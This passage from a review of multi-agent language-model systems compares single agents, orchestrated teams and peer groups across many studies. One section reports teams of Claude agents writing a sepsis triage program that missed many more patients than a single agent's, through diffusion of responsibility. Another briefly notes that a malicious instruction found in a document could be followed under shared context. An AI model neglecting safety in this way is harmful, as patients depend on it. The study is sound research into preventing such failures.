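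The original claim is therefore too broad. On average, debate neither helps nor hurts agents that only count each other's answers, and some current models do better by a few points. But all these experiments gave every agent the same question and no private information, so the agents could only compare attempts at the same problem. The hospital sessions have different files, so one session can send another information that the recipient had no way of working out.

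### When a group matches a centre

In *Mesh Inference*, Xu deals with agents that have different information. Each agent has a private *anchor*, a value based on its own data. (This differs from the anchor in the April protocol, which is an average over stored messages.) It publishes an estimate, admits the estimates of others with weights of its own choosing, and adjusts its estimate until it fits both its anchor and the admitted messages as well as possible. For a single quantity, and leaving out a term for stored memories, an agent comes to rest when

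estimate = (μ × anchor + Σ *w* × admitted estimate) ÷ (μ + Σ *w*)

where μ is the strength of its anchor and *w* the weight it gives each admitted estimate.

Xu proves that the agents always settle on one set of values, whatever non-negative weights they use, as long as every agent is connected, directly or indirectly, to one with an anchor. This happens because each estimate is a weighted average of the others and at least one fixed anchor, so disturbances fade. Delayed and lost messages do not change the result. In one of Xu's simulations, the agents settled correctly even though 60 per cent of the messages were lost.

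Convergence in this sense means that the estimates stop changing, and they can do so without agreeing. Take A and B again, with anchors of 10 and 16, and set all weights to 1. Each repeatedly averages its anchor with the other's latest estimate:

| Round | A's estimate | B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| start | 10 | 16 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 12.25 | 13.75 |
| final | 12 | 14 |

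After one round, A and B both have the best estimate, 13. In the next round, A averages its 10 with B's 13 and gets 11.5, as in the double-counting example. The two finally settle 2 apart.

A central program that minimised the same total misfit with the same weights would also arrive at 12 and 14. Matching that result is useful only if the weights suit the problem, and these weights suit one in which A and B measure two related quantities. If A and B measure the same quantity, the answer should be 13, and they come close to it only if they give each other's messages much more weight. With a weight of 10, they settle at about 12.9 and 13.1.

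In the more interesting case, neither agent could find the answer alone. In Xu's example, one agent knows the sum of two numbers and another knows their difference. Suppose two clinics have 30 patients waiting between them, and the first has 6 more than the second. Agent A knows only the total and starts by guessing 15 and 15. Agent B knows only the difference and starts with 3 and −3, the smallest pair that fits. They exchange guesses, and each changes the guess it receives as little as possible to make it fit what it knows. A receives 3 and −3, which add up to 0, and adds 15 to each. B receives 15 and 15, raises the first by 3 and lowers the second by 3. Both now have 18 and 12, the correct numbers.

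This rule for exchanging guesses is simpler than Xu's gradual adjustment, but the principle is the same. Neither agent knew the answer before the exchange, and each sent guesses rather than its measurement. The group created no information, because the total and the difference together already determined both numbers. Xu makes the same point about the general case.

### The conditions and the price

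Xu's main theorem gives the conditions under which the group reaches the same answer as a centre with access to everything. The agents' combined data must determine the answer, and the relationships must be linear with normally distributed (Gaussian) errors. Every agent with relevant data must have a path to every agent that needs it, and the agents in between must pass the information on. Receivers must admit a message if either its value or its source is new to them.

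The condition about sources conflicts with the April protocol's redundancy test. A second session that independently finds 47 days in different records would send a message much like the stored one, so the test would discard it and the confirmation it provides. Under the June theorem, the receiver has to keep the message and use lineage to tell an independent source from a repetition.

The theorem also assumes that agents forward observations unchanged, labeled with their original source, so that a receiver can count each source once even if it arrives by several routes. Having B send 16 instead of 13 is the same solution. Sessions under the April protocol mostly send remixes instead, and lineage records what went into a remix but not how much each part contributed.

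Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the group does as well as the centre. The group cannot do better, because the centre already has all the data and uses it optimally. The centre also needs only one round, while the number of rounds the group needs grows with the square of the longest distance between agents in the network. The delay hardly matters for three directly connected sessions, but doubling the length of a chain of agents roughly quadruples the number of rounds. Xu thinks a different way of passing messages could make the time grow only in proportion to the distance, at least in networks without loops.

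In return, the group gains independence from a centre, which is valuable when a hospital and an insurer each refuse to hand over their data. This protects the data only partly, because each answer reveals something about an agent's private data, and Xu shows that someone who can ask enough suitably varied questions can reconstruct it completely. In a simulation with six private numbers and two revealed per question, three questions were enough. A manager who owns all three sessions and all the files doesn't need this secrecy and can give everything to one session or to a program.

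Language models fall outside the theorem, because their conclusions are not linear combinations of what they read. In the linear case, an agent that misses a piece of information because of a broken connection falls back on its prior estimate for that piece, so the damage is limited to a less complete answer. In the non-linear case, Xu writes, a group may produce an answer to a new problem that goes beyond any combination of its members' views, and this answer may be an improvement or a confident error. If agents then act on the error and report back, it can return through other agents and grow stronger. Lineage would show where the claim came from but not whether it is true. For Xu, whether the result is "collective intelligence or confident noise" depends on whether such a group improves its answers, which remains an open question.

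## How one instance, a coordinated team and a group of peers compare

Every message in a group of copies comes from the same weights, so one instance could in principle write all the messages itself by taking each role in turn. Jiawei Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, turned this observation into a proposition and tested it. (Jiawei Xu is not the Hongwei Xu who designed the Mesh Memory Protocol.)

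### One instance in every role

The proposition concerns a group whose members share a model but have their own system prompts and tools. A routing rule decides whose turn it is. The imitating instance keeps one record of the work. At each turn it takes on the next member's system prompt, reads the text that member would have read, and writes that member's message. At the hospital, it would write the draft as the drafter, object to the figure of 41 days as the checker, and then reply as the drafter.

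According to the proposition, both procedures produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities if three conditions hold:

1. A tool given the same input always has the same effect.
2. The choice of the next member depends only on the visible record and the tools' outputs.
3. The model picks its words deterministically, or uses the same random draws in both procedures.

The proof is by induction over the turns. Both procedures start from the same task. Suppose that their records agree up to some turn. By the second condition, the same member comes next. Both procedures then give the same model the same prompt and record, so it produces the same message by the third condition. By the first condition, any tool the message calls returns the same result. The records therefore agree after this turn, and so after every later one.

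The third condition is stricter than necessary. The proposition is only that each transcript has the same probability under both procedures, and this would still hold with independent random draws, even though two particular runs would differ.

The more important restriction is that every member reads the same record. The hospital sessions don't, because each has its own files. One instance could still imitate them if a program cleared its context before every turn and loaded only what the next member would have seen. But this amounts to running three sessions one after another, and the program would need access to every member's texts, like the single orchestrator in the objection that Hongwei Xu considers.

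Simultaneous work is hard to imitate because of its duration and order. Carlini's sixteen agents spent two weeks on their compiler, so one instance taking all their turns one after another might have needed up to 32 weeks. When two of the agents claimed the same task, the faster one got it. The record doesn't include the agents' speeds, so the second condition fails. An imitator could produce one plausible order of events, but it would need a model of the timing to get the probabilities of the different orders right.

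When a history is longer than the context window, Jiawei Xu and colleagues suggest replacing old turns with summaries, and maintain that the proposition still applies if the routing stays the same. That claim seems too broad, because the next message depends on the text the model reads, and a summary is a different text. The equality holds only if the separate members would have received the same summary.

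Tools cause trouble when their effects depend on something outside the record, as when a live waiting list returns 47 days on Monday and 48 on Tuesday. Separate sessions also make it easier to give each role its own permissions. A checker with read-only access that finds a malicious instruction in a document cannot follow it by changing the records. A single instance would still have the instruction in its context when it switched to a role that can change them.

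### What the imitation experiments tested

The experiments used a looser procedure than the one in the proof. Jiawei Xu and colleagues kept a single conversation and added each member's prompt at the end, so the simulated checker's input also included the drafter's instructions and all earlier turns. In one test, this raised the average input from 2,302 to 3,269 tokens per problem. The experiments therefore show whether one shared conversation works as well as separate calls, not whether it imitates them exactly.

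The main tests used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. Further tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku, from late 2024, and Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, so all three models are far behind current ones. The divisions of labour came from two programs that search for good ones automatically: AFlow, which already existed, and OneFlow, which the team designed to suit a single instance. The scores with GPT-4o mini, in per cent, were as follows:

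| Benchmark | Task | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | programming | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | programming | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA | questions on several texts | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
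| DROP | questions on a passage | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

With OneFlow's designs, one conversation did as well as separate calls or slightly better. With AFlow's designs, it did worse on four of the six benchmarks, and the average score fell from 78.9 to 77.7. If one conversation exactly imitated separate calls, their scores would differ only by chance, but the 3.7-point loss on HotpotQA is many times the variation between repeated runs. The extra text in the shared conversation probably changed the answers.

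The savings are also less certain than the scores. Software can reuse its computations for text the model has already processed, so one long conversation takes less computation than many overlapping ones. For GPT-4o mini, however, the researchers calculated this saving for an ideal case instead of measuring it. When they timed Qwen3-8B, using one conversation instead of several cut the time per problem from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds with AFlow's design but raised it from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds with OneFlow's.

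So separate copies add little to a good division of labour when the problem is short and everyone is allowed to see the materials. The hospital report could well be such a problem if the manager put all the files in one context window.

### Equal budgets and long histories

A single instance does not have to imitate a group. It could also spend the group's whole budget on its own line of thought. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that this should work at least as well. Let *C* be everything the single instance can read, *Y* the correct answer, and *M* the messages that the members of a group compute from *C*. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

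I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The reason is that anyone who has *C* could write the messages *M* and then decide exactly as the group would.

The argument assumes that the single instance uses its context perfectly and that no member of the group has information from outside that context. The inequality also compares the best possible predictors, however much computation they need, so it cannot be used to predict what a real model will achieve with 1,000 tokens.

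Tran and Kiela therefore compared a single instance with five team designs made of copies of the same model, using questions that require chaining several facts. They tested four models from 2025 (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro). Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. With a limit of 1,000, the single instance averaged 41.8 per cent and the best team, a debate, averaged 38.8. With a limit of 10,000, the single instance averaged 42.6 per cent and the best team 42.3. Teams were ahead only with a limit of 100, too few tokens for useful reasoning.

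Larger budgets therefore removed nearly all of the single instance's advantage in accuracy. The budgets were upper limits, however, and the single instance still used far fewer tokens than the teams.

The teams also solved some questions that the single instance did not. In one comparison on 1,175 questions, a single instance of Gemini 2.5 Flash and a team of its copies working in sequence both answered the same 265 correctly. Only the single instance was right on another 124, and only the team on another 72. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 39 per cent, against 33 for the single instance. Part of that difference may be chance, since two runs of a single instance can also give different answers.

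The assumption of perfect context use is the easiest to violate. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30 per cent of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single instance still led, but at 70 per cent the sequential team was clearly better. The single instance kept its lead when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. Randomly corrupted text is an artificial test, though, and the problem in a long-running job is normally that its history keeps growing.

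Anchan and Sen (2026) model this case in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. A single agent becomes less reliable as its context fills up. A series of fresh agents avoids that problem but loses some information at each hand-over. Their example is a ledger with one transaction per step. The task takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a hand-over note takes 300. They measure unreliability as the negative logarithm of the probability of success, so the values for successive steps can be added. A step with *c* tokens of context adds 0.002 + 0.000005*c* to this measure, and each hand-over adds another 0.02.

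With 50 transactions, the single agent's losses add up to 2.9, which gives it a 5.5 per cent chance of getting every step right. Using a fresh agent for every transaction raises this to 22 per cent, and using one for every five transactions raises it to 41 per cent, so very frequent hand-overs lose some of the benefit. For a ledger of fewer than 22 transactions, the single agent does better than a fresh agent for every transaction.

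These numbers are illustrative, but Anchan and Sen also measured both kinds of loss on a real ledger task with one model. They predicted from these measurements that five-step agents would start to win at a depth of 10 steps. The agents won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. Anchan and Sen did not test depths below 20 steps, so the crossing point at 10 is still only a prediction.

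This is the best support so far for Hongwei Xu's emphasis on work that outgrows a context window. But the benefit comes from starting fresh with a good note, which does not require several instances at once. One session that periodically clears its context and continues from its own summary has the same hand-over overhead and gets the same benefit.

### A centre or an exchange among peers

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a centre with peers directly. They gave the same prompts and tools to five arrangements:

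- a single agent
- independent agents, whose outputs a program joins together without checking them
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them
- a decentralised team, whose members exchange arguments in rounds until they settle on an answer
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between members

The centralised team is orchestrated parallelism with a model as the orchestrator. The decentralised team consists of peers, but without the structured fields, admission test and lasting memory of Hongwei Xu's protocol. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took part, the newest of them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in the main comparison every team consisted of copies of one model. Average success rates on five of the six benchmarks, in per cent, were as follows:

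| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Workbench | office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information on websites | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| PlanCraft | crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |

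The scores of the centralised team and the peers were never more than 5 points apart, but on Finance Agent and PlanCraft both differed from the single agent's by more than 20 points. Whether the task was divided mattered much more than who coordinated it. On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the centralised team scored 27.8, the single agent 34.4 and the independent agents 35.0. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench used only 20 problems per configuration, so each score is uncertain by about 20 points.

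The transcripts suggest why the tasks differ so much. In the financial analyses, one agent could study the news about a merger while others read the company's filings and estimated the effect on its operations. A single agent had to do all of this in turn, and did each part superficially. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, so only the third agent did necessary work. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports a similar pattern with newer models. General-purpose team designs scored lower than a single agent on two programming benchmarks, apparently because they broke up chains of dependent steps.

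Coordination also added turns. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average. Independent agents took 11.4 (58 per cent more), the decentralised team 26.1 (263 per cent more), the centralised team 27.7 (285 per cent more) and the hybrid 44.3 (515 per cent more).

Kim and colleagues report that all systems had the same reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial, but their other figures are hard to reconcile with equal token use. The centralised team and the single agent had almost the same overall success rate (46.3 and 46.6 per cent), yet the team had only a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. If the budget covered only some of the tokens used, the comparison gave the teams an advantage.

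Their best-known error figures also need careful reading, because they estimate from the transcripts how much extra work coordination failures cause and do not count wrong results. The reported error "amplification" was 17.2 times for independent agents, 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 times for hybrids and 4.4 times for centralised teams. By overall success rates, independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and centralised and decentralised teams failed about equally often. In a count of specific mistakes, centralised teams did slightly better than decentralised ones, with rates of 8.3 per cent against 11.2 per cent for overlooking something already established and 9.1 per cent against 11.5 per cent for contradictions. An orchestrator that reads everything is well placed to notice both kinds of mistake.

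Kim and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45 per cent of the tasks. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 further cases. The statistical evidence for it is weaker than this suggests, because the relevant coefficient is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The table also includes an exception to the rule, in which peers outperformed a single agent that already solved 62.9 per cent of the Workbench tasks.

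Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. An orchestrator talked to the customer, a second copy of the same model operated the database, and a third advised on company policy. The three shared a token budget based on what a single agent had used. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business, and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

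This team's design was flawed, however, because its orchestrator made plans without seeing the descriptions of the database tools. About three-quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run it on the full set of conversations. The result is therefore a warning about badly informed orchestrators, but weaker evidence about orchestration in general.

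### Finished work as information

Much larger differences between forms of coordination appear in Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, which varies what each agent knows when it decides on its role. There are four main protocols:

| Protocol | What an agent knows when it starts | Who chooses its role | Score in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | the finished outputs of all earlier agents | the agent | 0.724 |
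| Coordinator | the coordinator's plan | the coordinator | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | the roles that the others intend to take | the agent | 0.510 |
| Shared | the roles that agents took in past tasks | the agent | 0.503 |

The pilot used eight copies of GPT-4.1-mini. The sequential protocol scored 44 per cent higher than the shared protocol, which is the study's headline figure, but only 13 per cent higher than the coordinator. In a larger test with sixteen agents, the sequential protocol scored 14 per cent higher than the coordinator with copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and about 12 per cent higher with copies of either DeepSeek v3.2 or GLM-5.

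Dochkina attributes the ranking to the quality of the information agents act on. An agent that can see finished work on the current task can tell what is missing and supply it, whereas announced intentions may change and roles from past tasks may not suit the new one. Agents that choose at the same time also tend to choose the same role. A coordinator prevents this duplication, but it must plan before any agent has done any work, and its misjudgements affect every agent.

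The explanation is plausible, but the sequential and coordinator protocols differ in two ways. Sequential agents choose their own roles and read one another's work, while the coordinator's workers do neither. The study did not test a coordinator that assigned roles one at a time after reading each finished output, which might have done just as well.

The low scores of the shared protocol also don't count against peers like the hospital sessions, because its agents were fully autonomous but could not communicate during a task. The successful sequential protocol is very close to the case that the imitation proposition covers, in which agents take turns in a fixed order and every later agent reads the record. One instance taking sixteen roles in a single conversation might have written the same output, but Dochkina reports no comparison with that setup.

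A language model scored all the output for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. No human graded any of it, and the tasks were synthetic. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may give long answers higher scores. This would affect the comparison because agents that build on each other's finished text may well produce a fuller document than agents that work in parallel. Using the same judge for every protocol does not remove this bias if the protocols produce different kinds of text.

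Another result in the study also calls for caution. In a test with fixed roles, the small GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.689. Dochkina takes this as a sign that strong models need freedom to organise themselves, but a fault in the scoring or the set-up would explain it equally well. Finished outputs probably help, since the advantage over the coordinator was consistent across three models, although the size of the benefit is uncertain until the results are checked by people or with tests that have known answers.

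### When the models differ

The comparisons so far concern copies of one model. Jiawei Xu and colleagues also used AFlow to design teams that combine GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. One instance cannot imitate such a team because it has only one set of weights. On DROP, the mixed team scored 85.5 per cent, higher than any arrangement of GPT-4o mini alone but lower than a team made only of Haiku, which scored 87.5. On HotpotQA, the mixed team scored 75.1 and the best unmixed team scored 74.7, a difference within the variation between runs.

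Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixtures of stronger and weaker models on the web-browsing benchmark. On average, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points less than teams made only of the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points more. In one exception, a team of strong Claude models scored 42 per cent under a weak Claude orchestrator and 32 per cent under a strong one. In all three model families, strong models were more useful as workers than as the orchestrator.

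Mixing models therefore did not reliably improve results in these tests, although groups of different models were better at overturning wrong majorities in the debates Ferreira and colleagues studied. The value of mixing models probably depends on whether they make different mistakes, and the models in these two pilots were not chosen on that basis.

### Responsibility in a team

A team can also complete its task and still do something that none of its members would have done alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one as project manager and eight as programmers. The manager divided the job into eight modules and assigned them to the programmers, who shared a workspace but could not message each other.

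One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The two goals were incompatible by design, and the agents had to decide which to give up.

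The teams' programs missed more patients than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 with the older Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a good result on one task nor a stronger model therefore guarantees that a team will do well on another task.

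Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Team members were less likely to test the complete program, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. Those that did were less likely to fix the problem, often because the fault lay outside their module. Across all models, the single agent's detection rate was 24 points higher than the team's. Among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and attempts at repair, the difference was only 4 points.

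That comparison suggests a cause but does not prove it. Another model labelled the behaviour from the transcripts, and it had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its labels despite instructions to ignore it. In the news task, the same behaviour explained the gap consistently for only one model.

The interventions are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the team and observed the result. Reviewing each module did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider safety. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not help either. A group chat helped somewhat with the two newest models. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the system's safety requirements. On the sepsis task, this combination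 raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, to about the single agent's level.

The ordinary team in this study had an orchestrator, so its failure shows that an orchestrator doesn't automatically take responsibility for the whole. Peers had the problem too. In a third task, a flat group of agents wrote consulting proposals by exchanging messages. When the agents ran on Opus 4.1, another Claude model judged their proposals less ethical than a single agent's. Adding an independent ethics lead closed that gap.

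The remedy resembles the role of the compliance session in Hongwei Xu's sprint. These experiments produced a similar effect with an ordinary shared workspace and no admission test, which supports the suspicion that the role was what mattered in the sprint.

### One agent for each user

The members of these teams had a common goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead studied agents that each serve a different person but have to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or a queue for software changes. They compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, using the same model for both. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

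Teams with a message channel did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, they achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result for the computing budget, against 64 for the coordinator and 7 for teams without messages. In the software queue they achieved 81 per cent, against 92 for the coordinator. Teams fell short partly because agents did less as the group grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action on the budget fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen.

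Direct messages did not always help. In the clinic, where all agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams handled 81.0 per cent of urgent patients correctly without direct messages and 69.5 per cent with them. In 57 per cent of these teams' failures where the facts arrived over several calls, the responsible agent had all the relevant facts but still did not make the booking. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish before ending the call raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams with messages from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The coordinator's success rate was 84.3 per cent, but without these instructions.

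The group orders show most clearly how a peer can fail to take account of a message. One user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the user's agent passed it on. In at least 94 per cent of cases the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but in only 47 to 67 per cent was it in that agent's context when it ordered. The other messages were still waiting to be added to its context. Agents that had the request in context honoured it 56 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 19 to 36 per cent for agents that did not.

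Paliskara and colleagues then repeated failed orders under a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of the repeated orders honoured the request, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran them without the rule. Letting only one lead agent pay made almost no difference.

The Mesh Memory Protocol's admission test is likewise of little use if a session acts before reading its messages. This could happen with the Claude Code plugin, which leaves sessions to fetch the full messages themselves. A platform could require peers to read all waiting messages before any irreversible step, while leaving each peer free to reject them.

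## Measuring what a group adds to its members

Suppose that three instances working together solve 72 per cent of a set of problems, while a single run of the same model solves 60 per cent. The group appears to be 1.2 times as good. But three instances also use about three times as much computation, and one instance with that whole budget might solve 75 per cent:

72 ÷ 60 = 1.20

72 ÷ 75 = 0.96

*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the second ratio, *collaboration gain*, as the group's performance divided by the best performance a single agent can achieve with the same total budget. In this example the group performs worse than one instance given the whole budget, and the apparent gain of 1.20 came from the extra computation. Fan and colleagues say a feature of the group's design produces a real gain only if the ratio stays reliably above 1.

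### Budgets and baselines

Whether the group outperforms the single agent depends on whether the budget is measured in time or tokens. If the three instances work at the same time and each takes as long as the single run, matching elapsed time gives the single agent one run, and the gain is 1.20. Matching tokens makes the gain 0.96. A hospital manager who needs the report by morning may care more about the first figure, while whoever pays for the tokens may care more about the second.

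A token budget can count all tokens or only generated ones. Three sessions that each read the same 20,000-token file take in 60,000 tokens, while one session takes in 20,000. This repetition counts against the group only if the budget includes all tokens. Fan and colleagues vary the unit according to what limits the task, such as tokens, samples or tool calls.

The single agent can also spend its budget in several ways. Fan and colleagues have the agent deliberate for longer when a task has one product, such as a program. When contributions add up, as in a search for many targets, they split the budget among independent runs and add the results. For a set of problems, they count a problem as solved if any of several independent attempts solves it.

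This last baseline can be very hard to beat. If each attempt succeeded independently 60 per cent of the time, at least one of three would succeed 93.6 per cent of the time, and the group's gain would fall to 0.77. But a single agent benefits from the extra attempts only if it can tell which one is right, for instance by running a test. Without such a test, the comparison is unfair because only the group has to commit to one answer.

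Fan and colleagues' own case study shows how much these choices matter. Its one task was to write a navigation app with a budget of 20,000 tokens. A small Qwen3 model worked alone or in a chain of three instances with the roles of chief executive, technology chief and programmer. The measure of quality was the product of three scores. The last column below instead uses their average:

| System | Completeness | Runs | Consistency | Gain (product) | Gain (average) |
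|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.35 | 1 | 0.76 | | |
| Three instances | 0.42 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.26 | 1.06 |
| The same, with a coding model as programmer | 0.60 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.85 | 1.15 |
| Five agents, three of them programmers | 0.23 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Most of the 26 per cent gain disappears when the average is used, although the programs are the same. The figure of 1.85 is also questionable, because the coding model might have done as well alone. Fan and colleagues require the single agent to use the most capable model in the group, but the single agent's scores did not change when the coding model joined. In the five-agent chain, adding instances destroyed earlier work when the second programmer replaced a program of many files with a single script.

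### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Collaboration gain cannot show where a group's advantage comes from, so some researchers examine how information about an outcome is distributed among the group's members. The *mutual information* between a source X and an outcome Y, written I(X; Y), is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

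With two sources, *partial information decomposition* divides the total into four parts:

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

The redundant part is available from either source alone, each unique part from only one of them, and the synergistic part only from both together.

A staircase light controlled by a switch at each end of the stairs shows pure synergy. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, a relation called exclusive-or. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing one position gives 0 bits about the light, because the light is still equally likely to be on or off. Knowing both gives 1 bit. The first two equations then imply that the redundant and unique parts are zero, since no part can be negative, so the whole bit is synergistic.

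If two bits each copy the outcome, either one alone gives 1 bit of information about it, and together they still give only 1 bit. The unique and synergistic terms in the equations must then be zero, so the whole bit is redundant.

Real work usually mixes the parts. In the hospital, the checker has two figures for the average wait, 47 days with transferred patients and 41 without them, and another session has the rule on whether they count. The rule alone gives almost no information about the correct figure, while the checker's information alone narrows it to two candidates. If the rule was equally likely to include or exclude transferred patients, the checker supplies most of the information as a unique part, and the last bit, which decides between 41 and 47, is synergistic.

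The case of the two copied bits matters most for instances of one model. If X₂ always equals X₁, learning X₂ after X₁ adds nothing, whatever the outcome is. This applies to two instances with the same weights, the same context and no random draws. They can supply synergy only once something makes them differ, such as separate files, roles, memories or random draws. Riedl and Rosas (2026) call this the *differentiation requirement* in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Differing is not sufficient, since two sessions can also differ in ways unrelated to the outcome.

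Riedl and Rosas point out that redundancy makes a system robust, while synergy is fragile. If one of two identical sessions crashes, the other still has the answer, but someone who can see only one of the staircase switches cannot tell whether the light is on.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy among copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that could not send each other messages. In each game, ten agents had to choose whole numbers from 0 to 50 whose sum matched a hidden target. They did not know the size of the group or the others' guesses. After each round they learned only whether the sum was "too high" or "too low".

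Identical agents are bad at this game. If all ten guess 25, the sum is 250. If that is too high and they all go down to 12, the sum is 120, and they can keep overshooting in both directions. Ten equal guesses can only add up to a multiple of ten. To reach 123, for example, seven agents could guess 12 and three could guess 13, but nobody can tell each agent which number to guess.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The *plain* prompt explained the game and advised agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The *persona* prompt also gave every agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust one's own guess to complement the group. Riedl calls this the *theory-of-mind* prompt, after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds.

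For the analysis, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from every guess and sorted the results into two classes, high and low. The group's error is the sum of these deviations. Three tests then measured how well one round predicted the next:

- The *emergence capacity* test takes two agents at a time and measures the synergy between their present guesses about their joint next guesses. A group's score is the median over all pairs.
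- The *practical criterion* measures how well the group's error predicts its own next value, and subtracts what each agent's guess predicts about that value. A positive result indicates synergy. A negative one is inconclusive, because the subtraction counts redundant information several times.
- The *coalition test* measures how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, and how much they add to the best pair among them.

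Such estimates tend to be too high in short games, so Riedl compared them with estimates from shuffled versions of the same data. One shuffle rearranged short blocks of rounds for all agents together, which destroyed longer sequences. The other exchanged guesses between agents within a round, which kept the group's sum but destroyed any lasting roles. A further control used simulated agents that each searched by halving the range and ignored the others. This control matters because agents that merely react to the same feedback also produce patterns over time.

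A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect, so a small value is evidence of an effect.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above zero | *p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | *p* = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | *p* = 0.02 |
| Three agents predict the group's next error | *p* = 0.974 | *p* = 0.846 | *p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
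| Synergy between pairs, three classes, after removing time trends | *p* = 0.0004 | *p* = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | *p* = 0.991 |
| Synergy between pairs, three classes, compared with independent searchers | *p* = 0.999 | *p* = 0.896 | *p* = 0.025 |

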